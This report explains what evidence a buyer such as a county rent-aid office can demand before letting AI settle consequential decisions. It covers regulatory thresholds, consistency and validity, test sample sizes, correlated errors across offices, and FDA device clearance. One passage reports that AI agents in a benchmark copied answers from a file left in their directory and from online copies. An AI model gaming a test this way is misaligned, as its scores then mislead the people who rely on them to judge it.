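# What evidence of reliability should buyers demand before delegating consequential decisions to AI?

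## Delegating decisions to AI and the kinds of evidence a buyer can ask for

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting the system's output settle it. This can happen openly, as when software approves a loan with no person involved, or in practice, when an official signs every decision but rarely departs from what the software recommends. Either way, the buyer needs a *warrant*, which is anything that entitles it to rely on a tool for a stated use, such as a trial, a validation study or an enforceable guarantee.

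Organisations have long bought tools whose workings they could not judge for themselves. Hospitals buy scanners, civil services buy aptitude tests, banks buy credit scores and governments buy many kinds of products. Four systems developed to give buyers grounds for trust: medical device approval, validation of hiring tests, credit model validation and public procurement. They mostly deal with tools made for one job and overseen by people who know that job's methods. Many AI products are general-purpose, and the people who set them up may have no training in statistics or software. It is unclear how much of the older practice still works for these products.

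### A county rent-aid office

A hypothetical county office decides 20,000 applications a year for emergency rent aid, about 80 every working day. Caseworkers check each household's income, arrears and address against the county's rules and judge how close the household is to losing its home. The office has no data scientist. A vendor offers it a general-purpose AI model, licensed from another company and configured with the county's rules. The model reads each file and recommends approval or denial with a short reason.

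The county is the buyer, the caseworkers are the users, and the vendor sells a product it only partly built. A wrong denial may put a family on the street, and a wrong approval spends money from a fund that another family needed.

### When an output settles a decision

A consequential decision is one with a legal, financial, medical or similarly serious effect on a person, such as whether they receive rent aid. Lawmakers have found it harder to define how large a role an AI tool must play in such a decision before the tool needs special care.

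The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for US federal agencies, defines which uses of AI are "high-impact." Under its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, health and safety, access to housing, credit, insurance and employment, and access to critical government services. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including deciding who receives a federal benefit and who keeps it. An agency that concludes such a use is not high-impact must document that finding for its chief AI officer.

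The meaning of "principal basis" matters because an office that buys such a tool will usually keep a person somewhere in the process. OMB acknowledges that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human-resources agency, has since explained how the phrase applies to hiring. Under OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), the test is what actually justifies the decision. If an official reads the applicant's documents, weighs them against the requirement and reaches a conclusion that rests on those documents, the AI summary in the file is generally not the principal basis. If officials in practice approve outputs without looking at the underlying record, the output is the principal basis, regardless of the written procedure. The same is true if an official's written reasons for a rejection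 merely restate the AI's.

OPM's test relies on the documented record, which is a weakness when the same software can draft the reasons for a decision. A cruder check is to count how often caseworkers overturn the model's recommendations. If the rent-aid model errs on 5% of files, it produces 1,000 wrong recommendations a year, and careful caseworkers should overturn about that many. If they overturn only a dozen, either the model is far more accurate than anyone thought or caseworkers are signing off without really checking the files.

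Colorado set a lower threshold. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines a "consequential decision" as one about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in a listed domain, such as essential government services or public benefits. The act covers any tool that "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. It does not cover a tool that only summarises or organises a file for a human reader. The governor signed the act on 14 May 2026, according to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), but it applies only to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

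California's rules on the subject start on the same day and are much narrower. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover a system only if a business uses it to "substantially replace" human decision-making. A system is out of scope if a reviewer understands its output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. The rules do not cover public benefits.

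Suppose the rent-aid model recommends a denial, and a trained caseworker with power to overrule it reads the file and agrees. Colorado's definition would probably cover the recommendation. California's test would not, even if the rules extended to benefits. Under the federal test, coverage would depend on whether the caseworker's own reading of the documents justified the denial. The federal memorandum binds only federal agencies, so the county has to choose its own threshold. The functional test suits its purpose best, because the county needs to know when it has stopped deciding for itself. The European Union offers no finished alternative yet, because the duties for the AI Act's main list of high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

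### The model and the configuration

Since August 2025, the EU act has required makers of general-purpose models to document what their models can and cannot do. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the legal definition of such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its maker brings it to market. Large language models, which produce text in response to text, are a familiar example. The regulator contrasts them with a model trained for one narrow task, such as spotting faulty components on a production line. The required documentation covers the model in general. The maker has never seen the county's rule on lodgers' income, so it cannot report how the model handles that rule.

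The county would be using a *configuration*, meaning a particular version of the model with particular instructions, rule documents, connected tools and settings, used by caseworkers in a particular way. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence measured on the exact configuration in use. When the instructions, the model, a tool or the workflow changes, the organisation should record the change and retest whatever it affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

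Their example is a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and the technician follows it, though no single component has failed on its own. The same could happen with rent aid if last year's income table were still in the document folder. The model would cite it fluently, and the caseworker, seeing a table and a citation, would sign.

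A configuration can also change without anyone deciding to change it. The county board raises the income limit in July, the vendor moves to a newer model in September, and by November the caseworkers no longer open the attachments because they have found the summaries good. OMB calls a change in the software or its conditions of use a "significant modification" if it makes earlier evaluations misleading. From January, Colorado will require developers to tell their customers about material updates, including relevant changes to model parameters and default settings, but a developer can't notify the county that its own caseworkers have stopped reading the attachments.

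The county also cannot look inside the model. OMB anticipated this problem for federal agencies, which must test high-impact AI before they deploy it. An agency without access to the code, the model or the data may send queries to the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and receive the results. A county with no technical staff could in principle use either method, though in the second the vendor tests its own product.

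### Accuracy, reliability and validity

Vendors tend to quote accuracy, the share of cases in which the output is correct by a stated standard. The standard deserves as much attention as the share, because errors in it can distort the result. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested models on a well-known benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) that simulates airline customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key. When Rabanser and colleagues scored the same models on only the 26 sound tasks, measured accuracy rose significantly.

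Reliability is how dependably a configuration performs across repeated runs, ordinary variations in input, kinds of case and time. Two tools with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose both are right on 95% of the county's 20,000 files. Tool A gives the same answers on every run and always misreads the same 1,000 files, all from self-employed applicants. Tool B has a 5% chance of error on any file each time it runs. If its errors are independent and the answer is always yes or no, two runs of Tool B will disagree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of files, or about 1,900 households.

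Rabanser and colleagues turn this difference into a score. For each task they take the success rate *p* over repeated runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. A tool that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1 for it, and a tool that succeeds half the time scores 0. Over many runs, Tool A would score 1 and Tool B 0.81. The higher score does not make Tool A the better purchase, because Tool A decides wrongly for a whole class of applicants. But an auditor can find that pattern and send self-employed cases to a caseworker. Tool B's errors follow no such pattern, so two families with identical papers can get opposite answers, and an applicant who reapplies may get a different answer.

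This kind of consistency is one of four dimensions they measure. The others are robustness to rewording and technical faults, predictability (whether the model's stated confidence tracks its success), and safety, defined narrowly as how often the model breaks its constraints and how bad the consequences are. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Accuracy rose over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Models that could solve a task often failed on some of the five attempts, and some still had trouble when the same instruction was reworded. The newest models did break their constraints much less often.

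The evidence is limited for a county's purposes because it covers only two benchmarks, neither of which involves benefit claims, and a single software set-up for each. It still shows that a buyer cannot infer reliability from an accuracy score. Predictability matters particularly to the rent-aid office, which might hope to let the model decide the files where it reports high confidence and pass the rest to staff. That plan needs confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. This ability had generally improved in recent models on the customer-service tasks, but not on a more open-ended set of research and file-handling tasks, where it had declined in some of the latest models.

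How much this matters depends on the degree of delegation. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person catches the failures. The same agent may be unacceptable if it works alone. An office can move from the first situation to the second without any change in the software if its staff gradually start approving the agent's output without checking it.

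Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. A tool can lack validity even if it is consistent and, by the standard of past practice, accurate. For example, the rent-aid model might give every household a hardship score from 1 to 10 that is identical on every run and close to the scores caseworkers gave in past years. But if those caseworkers were short of time and had really been scoring how complete the paperwork was, the model has learned to find households with a bank statement and a letter from the landlord, while the office uses its score to judge who is about to be evicted. More runs and more test files of the same kind would not expose the mistake. Someone would have to examine what the score is based on, or compare it with what later happened to the households.

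### What four regimes ask

The established regimes differ in which of these weaknesses they are best at catching.

Medical device regulators ask whether a product is safe and effective for its intended use, which specifies the purpose, patients, setting and users. The evidence applies only to that use, so a good result in adults does not by itself support use in children.

For US civil-service hiring, the federal rule *§ 300.103 Basic requirements* (eCFR) requires an analysis of the job's duties and a "rational relationship" between the selection method and performance in the job. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) applies the same rule to AI-assisted steps in hiring.

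Banks that validate credit models want to know whether predictions match outcomes and whether someone independent has tried to find the model's flaws. Lenders learn whether a borrower repays, an advantage many other buyers lack.

Public purchasers ask whether they got what they specified, and what happens if they did not. A remedy in the contract gives the vendor a reason to meet the specification even when the buyer cannot judge the technology. The federal government has begun adapting its contracts to AI through an OMB memorandum that applies to solicitations issued since 30 September 2025 (*Federal Agencies Roll Out AI Strategy Plans*, National Law Review, 2025).

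### The question for the county

What must be shown, by whom, and about which configuration, before the office relies on the model?

The county can ask for evidence of the rate of wrong denials as well as overall accuracy, whether the same file gets the same answer twice, and whether a recommendation reflects need or only paperwork. This evidence could come from the company that made the model, the vendor that configured it, an outside tester, or the caseworkers, who know the rules best but have never validated anything. It should cover the configuration that staff will use on the first day and each version that replaces it.

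Before delegating any decisions to the model, the office could run it on live applications for some months and record its recommendations without showing them to the caseworkers, who would go on deciding as they do now. This shadow trial would give the county evidence from its own files.

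## How many test cases it takes to support an error rate

A shadow trial would give the county a count of the model's errors on a set of files. A vendor's claim of "under 1% errors" covers the share of wrong recommendations the configuration would make on all the files the office will ever give it. At 20,000 decisions a year, 1% is 200 wrong decisions. A test can't measure this overall error rate directly, but it can make a high rate implausible.

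### What a clean run establishes

Suppose the office checks *n* randomly chosen files and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the files are unrelated, each file has a chance of 1 − *p* of coming out right, so the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out any *p* that would produce such a run less than one time in twenty. The boundary is the *p* that solves

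(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.01 this gives 298.1, so the office needs 299 clean files to support "under 1%" at 95% confidence. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so a quick estimate of the highest error rate consistent with *n* clean files is 3/*n*.

| Claim | Wrong decisions a year at that rate | Clean files needed | Time to collect them at 80 a day |
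|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 1,000 | 59 | 1 day |
| Under 1% | 200 | 299 | 4 days |
| Under 0.1% | 20 | 2,995 | 7½ weeks |
| Under 0.01% | 2 | about 30,000 | 18 months |
| Under 0.001% | 1 every five years | about 300,000 | 15 years |

The 95% confidence level describes the test method, not the chance that a particular tool is reliable. If twenty vendors each offered a tool with a true error rate of exactly 1%, on average one of the tools would pass the 299-file test by luck. If a county tries many tools and buys the one with the clean record, that record is probably due in part to luck.

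A good tool can also easily fail this test. One with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 files without a mistake. A longer test can allow for some errors. With one error, the office needs about 470 files to support "under 1%", and with two it needs about 630. The office should choose its plan before testing. If it stops at 299 files when there are no errors and otherwise continues to 630, a tool with a 1% error rate gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises above 5%.

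Vendors will want to correct a fault and run the test again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be a long run without failures afterwards. The county would need new files for that run, because the vendor would already have seen the old ones.

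### Why 299 files may count for less

The calculation assumes that the test files resemble the live ones. Littlewood and Strigini say any prediction from testing depends on this, and add that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Files from a neighbouring county, or tidy ones the vendor picked, support a claim about those files only. A random draw from the office's own intake is much better, though a trial in June would miss winter heating arrears. The problem is harder when the test uses exam questions written for the purpose.

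Less obviously, related files provide less evidence than unrelated ones. Suppose 300 files fall into 30 groups of ten, and the tenants in each group have a landlord who supplies the same form letter. If the model misreads the letter once, it will probably misread it again. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation between errors within a group. With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 300 files provide about as much information as 107 unrelated ones. A test with no errors then supports only an error rate under 2.8%, or fewer than 560 wrong decisions a year. To support a rate under 1%, the office would need roughly 840 files.

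A clean run contains no errors from which to estimate *r*. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) include doubt about independence in the calculation instead of assuming that tests are independent. When they applied this approach to a nuclear plant's protection system, they found that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic. If failures come in clusters, software with an unacceptable failure rate can be very likely to get through a long test without failing.

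An average can also hide a few very serious errors. Suppose that in one file in 2,000 the model recommends denying aid to a family with a court eviction date that week. That would affect ten families a year, yet a 299-file test has an 86% chance of including none of these errors. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a high average score. The office could set a separate limit for grave errors. It would then need 2,995 files without a grave error to support a claim that the rate of such errors is under 0.1%, regardless of how many minor errors it allowed.

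Small groups of applicants pose a similar problem. If 5% of applicants are self-employed, a random sample of 299 contains about 15 of them. Fifteen files without errors are consistent with an error rate as high as 18% in that group. A random sample would need about 6,000 files to include 299 self-employed applicants, so the office would do better to select their files deliberately and test them separately.

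Finally, a model's score depends on the answer key, and mistakes in the key can change the score substantially. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 51.6% of tasks right in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* and 67.7% in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out tasks with known errors. In a shadow trial, the answer key is the caseworkers' decisions. If they are wrong on 2% of files, a perfect model will appear to make about six errors in 299 and fail. Reviewing only the files where the model and caseworker disagree would correct those apparent errors but miss every file where both made the same mistake. Having two caseworkers decide each test file separately and a supervisor settle their differences is safer, though slower.

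Using a second AI model to mark the answers is cheaper but less reliable. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that model judges systematically overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

The model must also have no access to the answer key. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where Rabanser and colleagues post their results, lists several leaks they had to fix in one benchmark. The directory open to the agent contained a file with the correct answer, and in many cases agents went straight to copies of the answers online. In the rent-aid office, a case note that already records which way the caseworker is leaning would leak the answer too.

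### Success once and success every time

An error rate describes a single pass through the files, but a household may depend on several. Suppose the office rechecks each file every month for eight months, using a model that is right 95% of the time. If the model's errors are independent from run to run, the chance of eight correct decisions is 0.95^8, or about 66%, so about a third of households will receive at least one wrong decision. If the model always fails on the same files, as Tool A did in the earlier example, 95% of households will get eight correct decisions and the other 5% will get eight wrong ones.

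Researchers separate these cases by running each task several times and reporting both the share of tasks an agent solves at least once and the share it solves every time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) did this on 500 software-repair tasks. They tested three models with two sets of supporting software and two randomness settings, and ran each combination ten times.

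| Agent | Average success per run | At least one success in five runs | Success in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Devstral-2's single-run success rate was 63.5%, but the share of tasks it completed five times in a row was well below that. This share was still far above the roughly 10% expected if every task were equally hard and the runs independent, because many tasks are reliably easy for it. The overall score also varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers looked at. Setting randomness to zero did not remove the variation, so a vendor's promise to use that setting does not guarantee repeatable answers. If two products score two points apart on a single run, the difference may be due to chance.

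Other studies find the same gap on different work. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which has 107 planning and optimisation tasks, one agent solved 47 tasks in at least one of three runs but only 14 in all three. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) includes an expense-reimbursement task, which is closer to benefits work. The models Opus and Qwen both had a best score of 0.80 on it, but Qwen's scores varied so much between runs that its best result was not reproducible. A third model, Doubao, scored 0.10 every time.

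Newer, more accurate models are only slightly more consistent. GPT-5.2 was 60.3% accurate and scored 0.795 on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* puts its successor, GPT-5.5, at 79.5% accuracy but only 0.829 consistency. With five runs of each of 26 tasks, that score implies that GPT-5.5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on roughly five to seven tasks. High consistency also doesn't prove that an agent is good. The least accurate agent on the tracker is right only 16.7% of the time, but it scores 0.80 because it fails so regularly.

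The rent-aid office can cheaply measure how consistent its own configuration is by running a few hundred files five times each. The repeat runs don't count as new cases in the 3/*n* formula, because results from the same file are closely related.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, each do 19 simulated office tasks ten times. Their final wording matched exactly less than 5% of the time, even when they had taken identical steps, so differences in phrasing are a poor warning sign. Differences in the steps were more informative. Models were correct 90.2% of the time where they mostly used the same tools in the same order, and 61.2% where the sequence varied more. Vague requests made both the steps and their details less consistent. This suggests clarifying the county's written rules before testing, since a rule that two caseworkers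 read differently will probably cause problems for the model too.

### One model in many offices

Suppose fifty counties of the same size buy the same configuration. At a 1% error rate, they will make 10,000 wrong decisions a year between them, as many as caseworkers with the same error rate would make. But caseworkers make different mistakes. One overlooks a page and another misreads a lodger's income, so a family refused by mistake has a good chance with the next person who reads the file. If three caseworkers each err independently on 5% of files, all three will be wrong on about one file in 8,000, compared with one in 20 for three offices using the same model, if it also has a 5% error rate and errs in the same way each time.

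Kleinberg and Raghavan set out the theory of this "algorithmic monoculture" in 2021. As *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises it, institutions that share a model have perfectly correlated errors and lose the benefit of having many decision-makers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) adds that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each buyer and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would. In practice, caseworkers' errors are not fully independent, since they attend the same training and interpret the same ambiguous rules, and some of a model's errors vary from run to run. The difference in correlation is therefore one of degree, but it is large.

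An office can't reproduce the judgment of a group of caseworkers by asking one model ten times. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents built on the same model had a correlation of 0.68. By the design-effect formula, ten such agents are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten of them was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

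Buying from different vendors helps less than one might hope, even when the vendors don't license the same underlying model. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and the more accurate models had more errors in common. They also simulated a job market where 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently and at random, almost every applicant would have got an interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got none, and the share was highest when all firms used the same model. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a version where firms had posts to fill, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when every firm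 used the same model.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how much of this overlap is peculiar to AI. When they reanalysed similar data and allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed. But they also showed that if all the models in a comparison are alike, their common blind spots will look like hard questions, so the data cannot show which explanation is right. Under either explanation, a refused family is in the same position, and a second vendor's model would still tend to miss many of the same cases as the first. Littlewood and Strigini described the same effect in conventional software, where programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Running several together therefore improves reliability much less than it would if their failures were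 independent. An office that wants a second model as a safeguard should measure how often both models are wrong on the same file.

### Error rates too low to show by testing

Testing stops being practical at the bottom row of the first table, which calls for 15 years of clean files. Littlewood and Strigini consider far stricter targets, such as the figure often quoted for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They imagine an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. The observer must therefore have watched a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more.

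Debugging does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures surface first and the remaining ones are increasingly hard to find. In one system they examined, the testing time needed rose from 22 to 70 times the average interval between failures as that interval lengthened. A developer's good record adds only a little evidence. With no other information, *n* successes in *n* projects imply a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next will succeed, so ten out of ten still leaves a one-in-twelve chance of failure. Combining several kinds of evidence is better than relying on one, but they judge the improvement too small to reach such extreme targets.

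But few buyers need a rate as low as one failure in a billion, and at ordinary rates earlier evidence can meaningfully reduce the testing required. In a simple case of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, earlier evidence acts like *b* additional clean cases, and the bound of 3/*n* becomes 3/(*b* + *n*). Suppose a neighbouring county has checked 2,000 files on the same configuration without an error, and the office thinks its own intake is similar enough to count half of them. Then *b* is 1,000, and the office needs about 2,000 clean files of its own to support "under 0.1%", not 3,000. A third of the evidence now depends on the judgement that the files are similar, so the office should write down its reasons. Testing adds almost nothing when a claim rests almost entirely on prior belief. To claim a million hours of reliable operation after testing for a thousand, an observer must essentially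 have believed in the million beforehand.

The office can collect the remaining test cases by monitoring the AI in use. If a caseworker independently decides 12 randomly chosen files a day after launch, the office will have 3,000 in a year, enough to support "under 0.1%" if the AI decided none of them wrongly. Complaints can't replace this audit, because many families who are wrongly refused never appeal and those wrongly approved have no reason to. However, errors affect real applicants while the evidence accumulates, and the old count is at best partly relevant to a new model version.

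Engineers facing the strictest reliability targets have often designed systems so that the software doesn't have to meet them. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which a plant's designers could never assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed them towards separate, redundant protection. The county could do something similar for its most serious error by requiring a caseworker to decide every application with a court eviction date before seeing the model's recommendation.

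## Medical devices: evidence tied to one intended use

An error-free run on the county's files supports claims only about files like those. Under US device law, the claim itself includes a similar limit. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States, judges whether a product meets a legal standard for the *intended use* that the maker has written down, not whether it works in general.

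UpDoc, a diabetes app, shows how specific an intended use can be. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes it as a prescription-only app that gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin instructions based on a treatment plan their healthcare provider has specified. Patients with type 1 diabetes should not use it.

The intended use also affects how much the maker has to prove, which is usually less when the maker claims less for its product. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) describes three classes of device. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration, record-keeping and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls, which can include performance standards or patient registries. Class III is for devices that support life, matter greatly to health or could pose an unreasonable risk, when general and special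 controls offer too little assurance.

### Three routes to market

*Premarket approval* is the most demanding route and the usual one for Class III devices. The maker must provide evidence giving reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Toward standardized premarket evaluation of computer aided diagnosis/detection products*). For high-risk devices, this includes clinical evidence.

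*De Novo* classification is for devices that have no legally marketed equivalent and do not need such heavy control. General controls, alone or with special controls, must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, according to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*. FDA also weighs the device's probable benefits against its risks. If FDA grants the request, it creates a new device category, and later makers can compare their own devices with this one, according to DiMe's *De Novo Preparation Guide*.

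That comparison is the basis of the third route, *510(k) clearance*, named after a section of the statute. The maker notifies FDA at least 90 days before selling the device and argues that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the *predicate*. According to ComplianceOnline's *Medical Device Premarket Notification (510k)*, the two devices must have the same intended use. They must also have the same technology, or the maker must show that the differences raise no new questions of safety and effectiveness and that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the old one. A device that is not substantially equivalent falls into Class III, though its maker can submit a De Novo request under FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021).

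Almost all AI devices take the third route. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj et al., 2025) examined all 903 devices on the FDA's public AI list at the end of August 2024.

| Route | What the maker must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | 2 |
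| De Novo | The same assurance for a new kind of device, given suitable controls | 22 |
| 510(k) clearance | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | 877 |
| Exempt from 510(k) | No premarket submission | 2 |

A "cleared" device has therefore met a weaker standard than one "proved effective". Clearance rests on a comparison with a predicate device, so it is only as reliable as the evidence for that predicate, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Windecker and colleagues point out that the rules even allow a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled to serve as a predicate.

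If thousands of patients have used the predicate device safely, that is still some evidence that a close copy is safe, just as the rent-aid office could count some of a neighbouring county's clean files as its own. The strength of that evidence depends on how close the copy is, which is harder to judge when the new device contains a component the old one lacked.

People often confuse clearance with approval. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *FDA authorizes first Software as a Medical Device incorporating a patient-facing LLM* calls UpDoc's clearance an "approval", and researchers regularly call the whole AI list "FDA-approved". In its clearance letter to UpDoc, FDA (2025) pointed the company to a regulation on "misbranding by reference to premarket notification", which bars makers from presenting clearance as official approval.

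The European Union also ties evidence to a stated purpose. An independent assessment body, rather than a central agency like the FDA, reviews all but the lowest-risk devices before the maker may apply the CE mark. Makers must issue public safety notices when they correct a device in use. But Europe has no dedicated public list of CE-marked AI devices, as Windecker and colleagues note, so most research on how much evidence supports AI devices comes from the United States.

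### UpDoc's clearance

In June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced the "first FDA-cleared clinical AI platform" for real-time patient care and care coordination. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that the company also called it the first medical software with patient-facing large language models to win clearance, and traces the announcement to a letter dated 23 December 2025. FDA reviewed the app for 85 days and lists it in its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database (K253281) under a more modest category, "Calculator, Drug Dose".

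The company's technical summary, which FDA published with the letter, explains how the app works. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the target blood glucose. At home, the patient reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking. The software applies the clinician's rule and tells the patient the next dose. No adjustment can exceed 20% unless the clinician decides otherwise. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

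The predicate was d-Nav, an earlier program that also calculates insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. Its patients enter their data on a keypad. UpDoc's summary lists the voice and chat interface as a key difference between the products, but the only differences FDA listed in its own comparison were the range of supported insulins and UpDoc's plan for future changes. FDA's decision summary does not use the term "language model." *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearances, adds that the public record does not identify the model, its version or its prompts.

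Under clinical studies, FDA wrote "Not applicable", and the company confirmed that it did no clinical testing for the submission. FDA relied mainly on usability studies and software documentation. In the usability studies, representative patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks, and FDA concluded that they could do so without errors that would compromise safety. The software documentation covered requirements, tests, risk analysis and cybersecurity in the detail FDA expects when a fault could seriously harm a patient. The public summary does not give the number of participants or any error rate.

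This is good evidence for the dose calculation. The law firm Steptoe describes the dosing logic as a locked, deterministic algorithm, with the language model handling only the conversation. A deterministic program always gives the same dose for the same inputs, so engineers can compare its output with the clinician's rule across normal, extreme and invalid values. They don't need a trial on patients to check that the software calculates correctly. The clinician is responsible for judging whether the rule suits the patient.

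It is harder to verify that the app will record what the patient says correctly. Suppose a patient says "one eighteen" and the app records 180. If the target range is 80 to 130, a reading of 118 calls for no change, but 180 may call for more insulin. The app would then calculate correctly from the wrong reading and produce the wrong dose. Averaging several readings would reduce the effect of a single error, but it would not help a patient whose accent causes errors every morning. A patient who mentions feeling "a bit wobbly" may be describing low blood sugar, and the safeguard for symptoms works only if the app records that as a symptom. Innolitics considers this the main risk left in such a design, where the model won't invent a dose but may extract the wrong facts.

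A hospital cannot tell from the public documents how often UpDoc records a spoken reading correctly, though FDA may have seen evidence that it did not publish. By the calculation in the previous section, 299 randomly chosen, unrelated readings without a mistake would support an error rate under 1%. That is a small test to ask a vendor to run.

A randomised Stanford trial tested an earlier version, a voice-based system, and ended in December 2022, according to Innolitics. DHInsights reports that the results, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023, showed that patients using the system reached the right insulin dose sooner, took their insulin more regularly and controlled their glucose better than patients receiving standard care. By January 2024, the company was reportedly using several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, which was released after the trial ended. The trial supports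 the general idea of adjusting insulin by voice under a doctor's plan, but it did not test the configuration that FDA cleared, and FDA's decision summary does not cite it.

The clearance supports the company's wider plans even less. DHInsights describes an agent that can adjust medication, order laboratory tests and check in with patients between visits, but the cleared indications do not mention ordering tests. In September 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had chosen it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system. That system would need its own intended use and evidence.

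### Changes agreed in advance

A device maker must normally submit a new 510(k) before making a major change to the intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that its maker may want to update every month. The maker can instead use a *predetermined change control plan*, which states in advance which changes it may make, how it will test each one and what result the test must reach. FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no new submission. FDA warns that if the maker departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety, selling the changed device without a new submission breaks the law.

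UpDoc's plan covers five kinds of change:

- default values, such as the target range for fasting glucose
- newly approved insulin products
- extra dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting
- the interface, including new languages such as Spanish and Mandarin
- new ways of entering the same data

For every kind of change, the FDA requires automated tests with a 100% pass rate, along with clinical and technical reviews and usability checks that depend on the risk. Insulin dosing must stay deterministic, and the core clinical decisions must not change. Data imported from another source must match manually entered data exactly, with no unit conversion errors.

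These conditions are strict, and they suit software that has one right answer for each input. They are less informative about the language model. Adding Mandarin counts as an interface change, but it also gives the model a new kind of input. FDA requires such changes to preserve "system accuracy" but has not published a figure for how accurately the app must understand speech. None of the five categories mentions replacing the language model. If the model's supplier withdrew the current version, UpDoc would have to judge whether the replacement could significantly affect safety and therefore needed a new submission.

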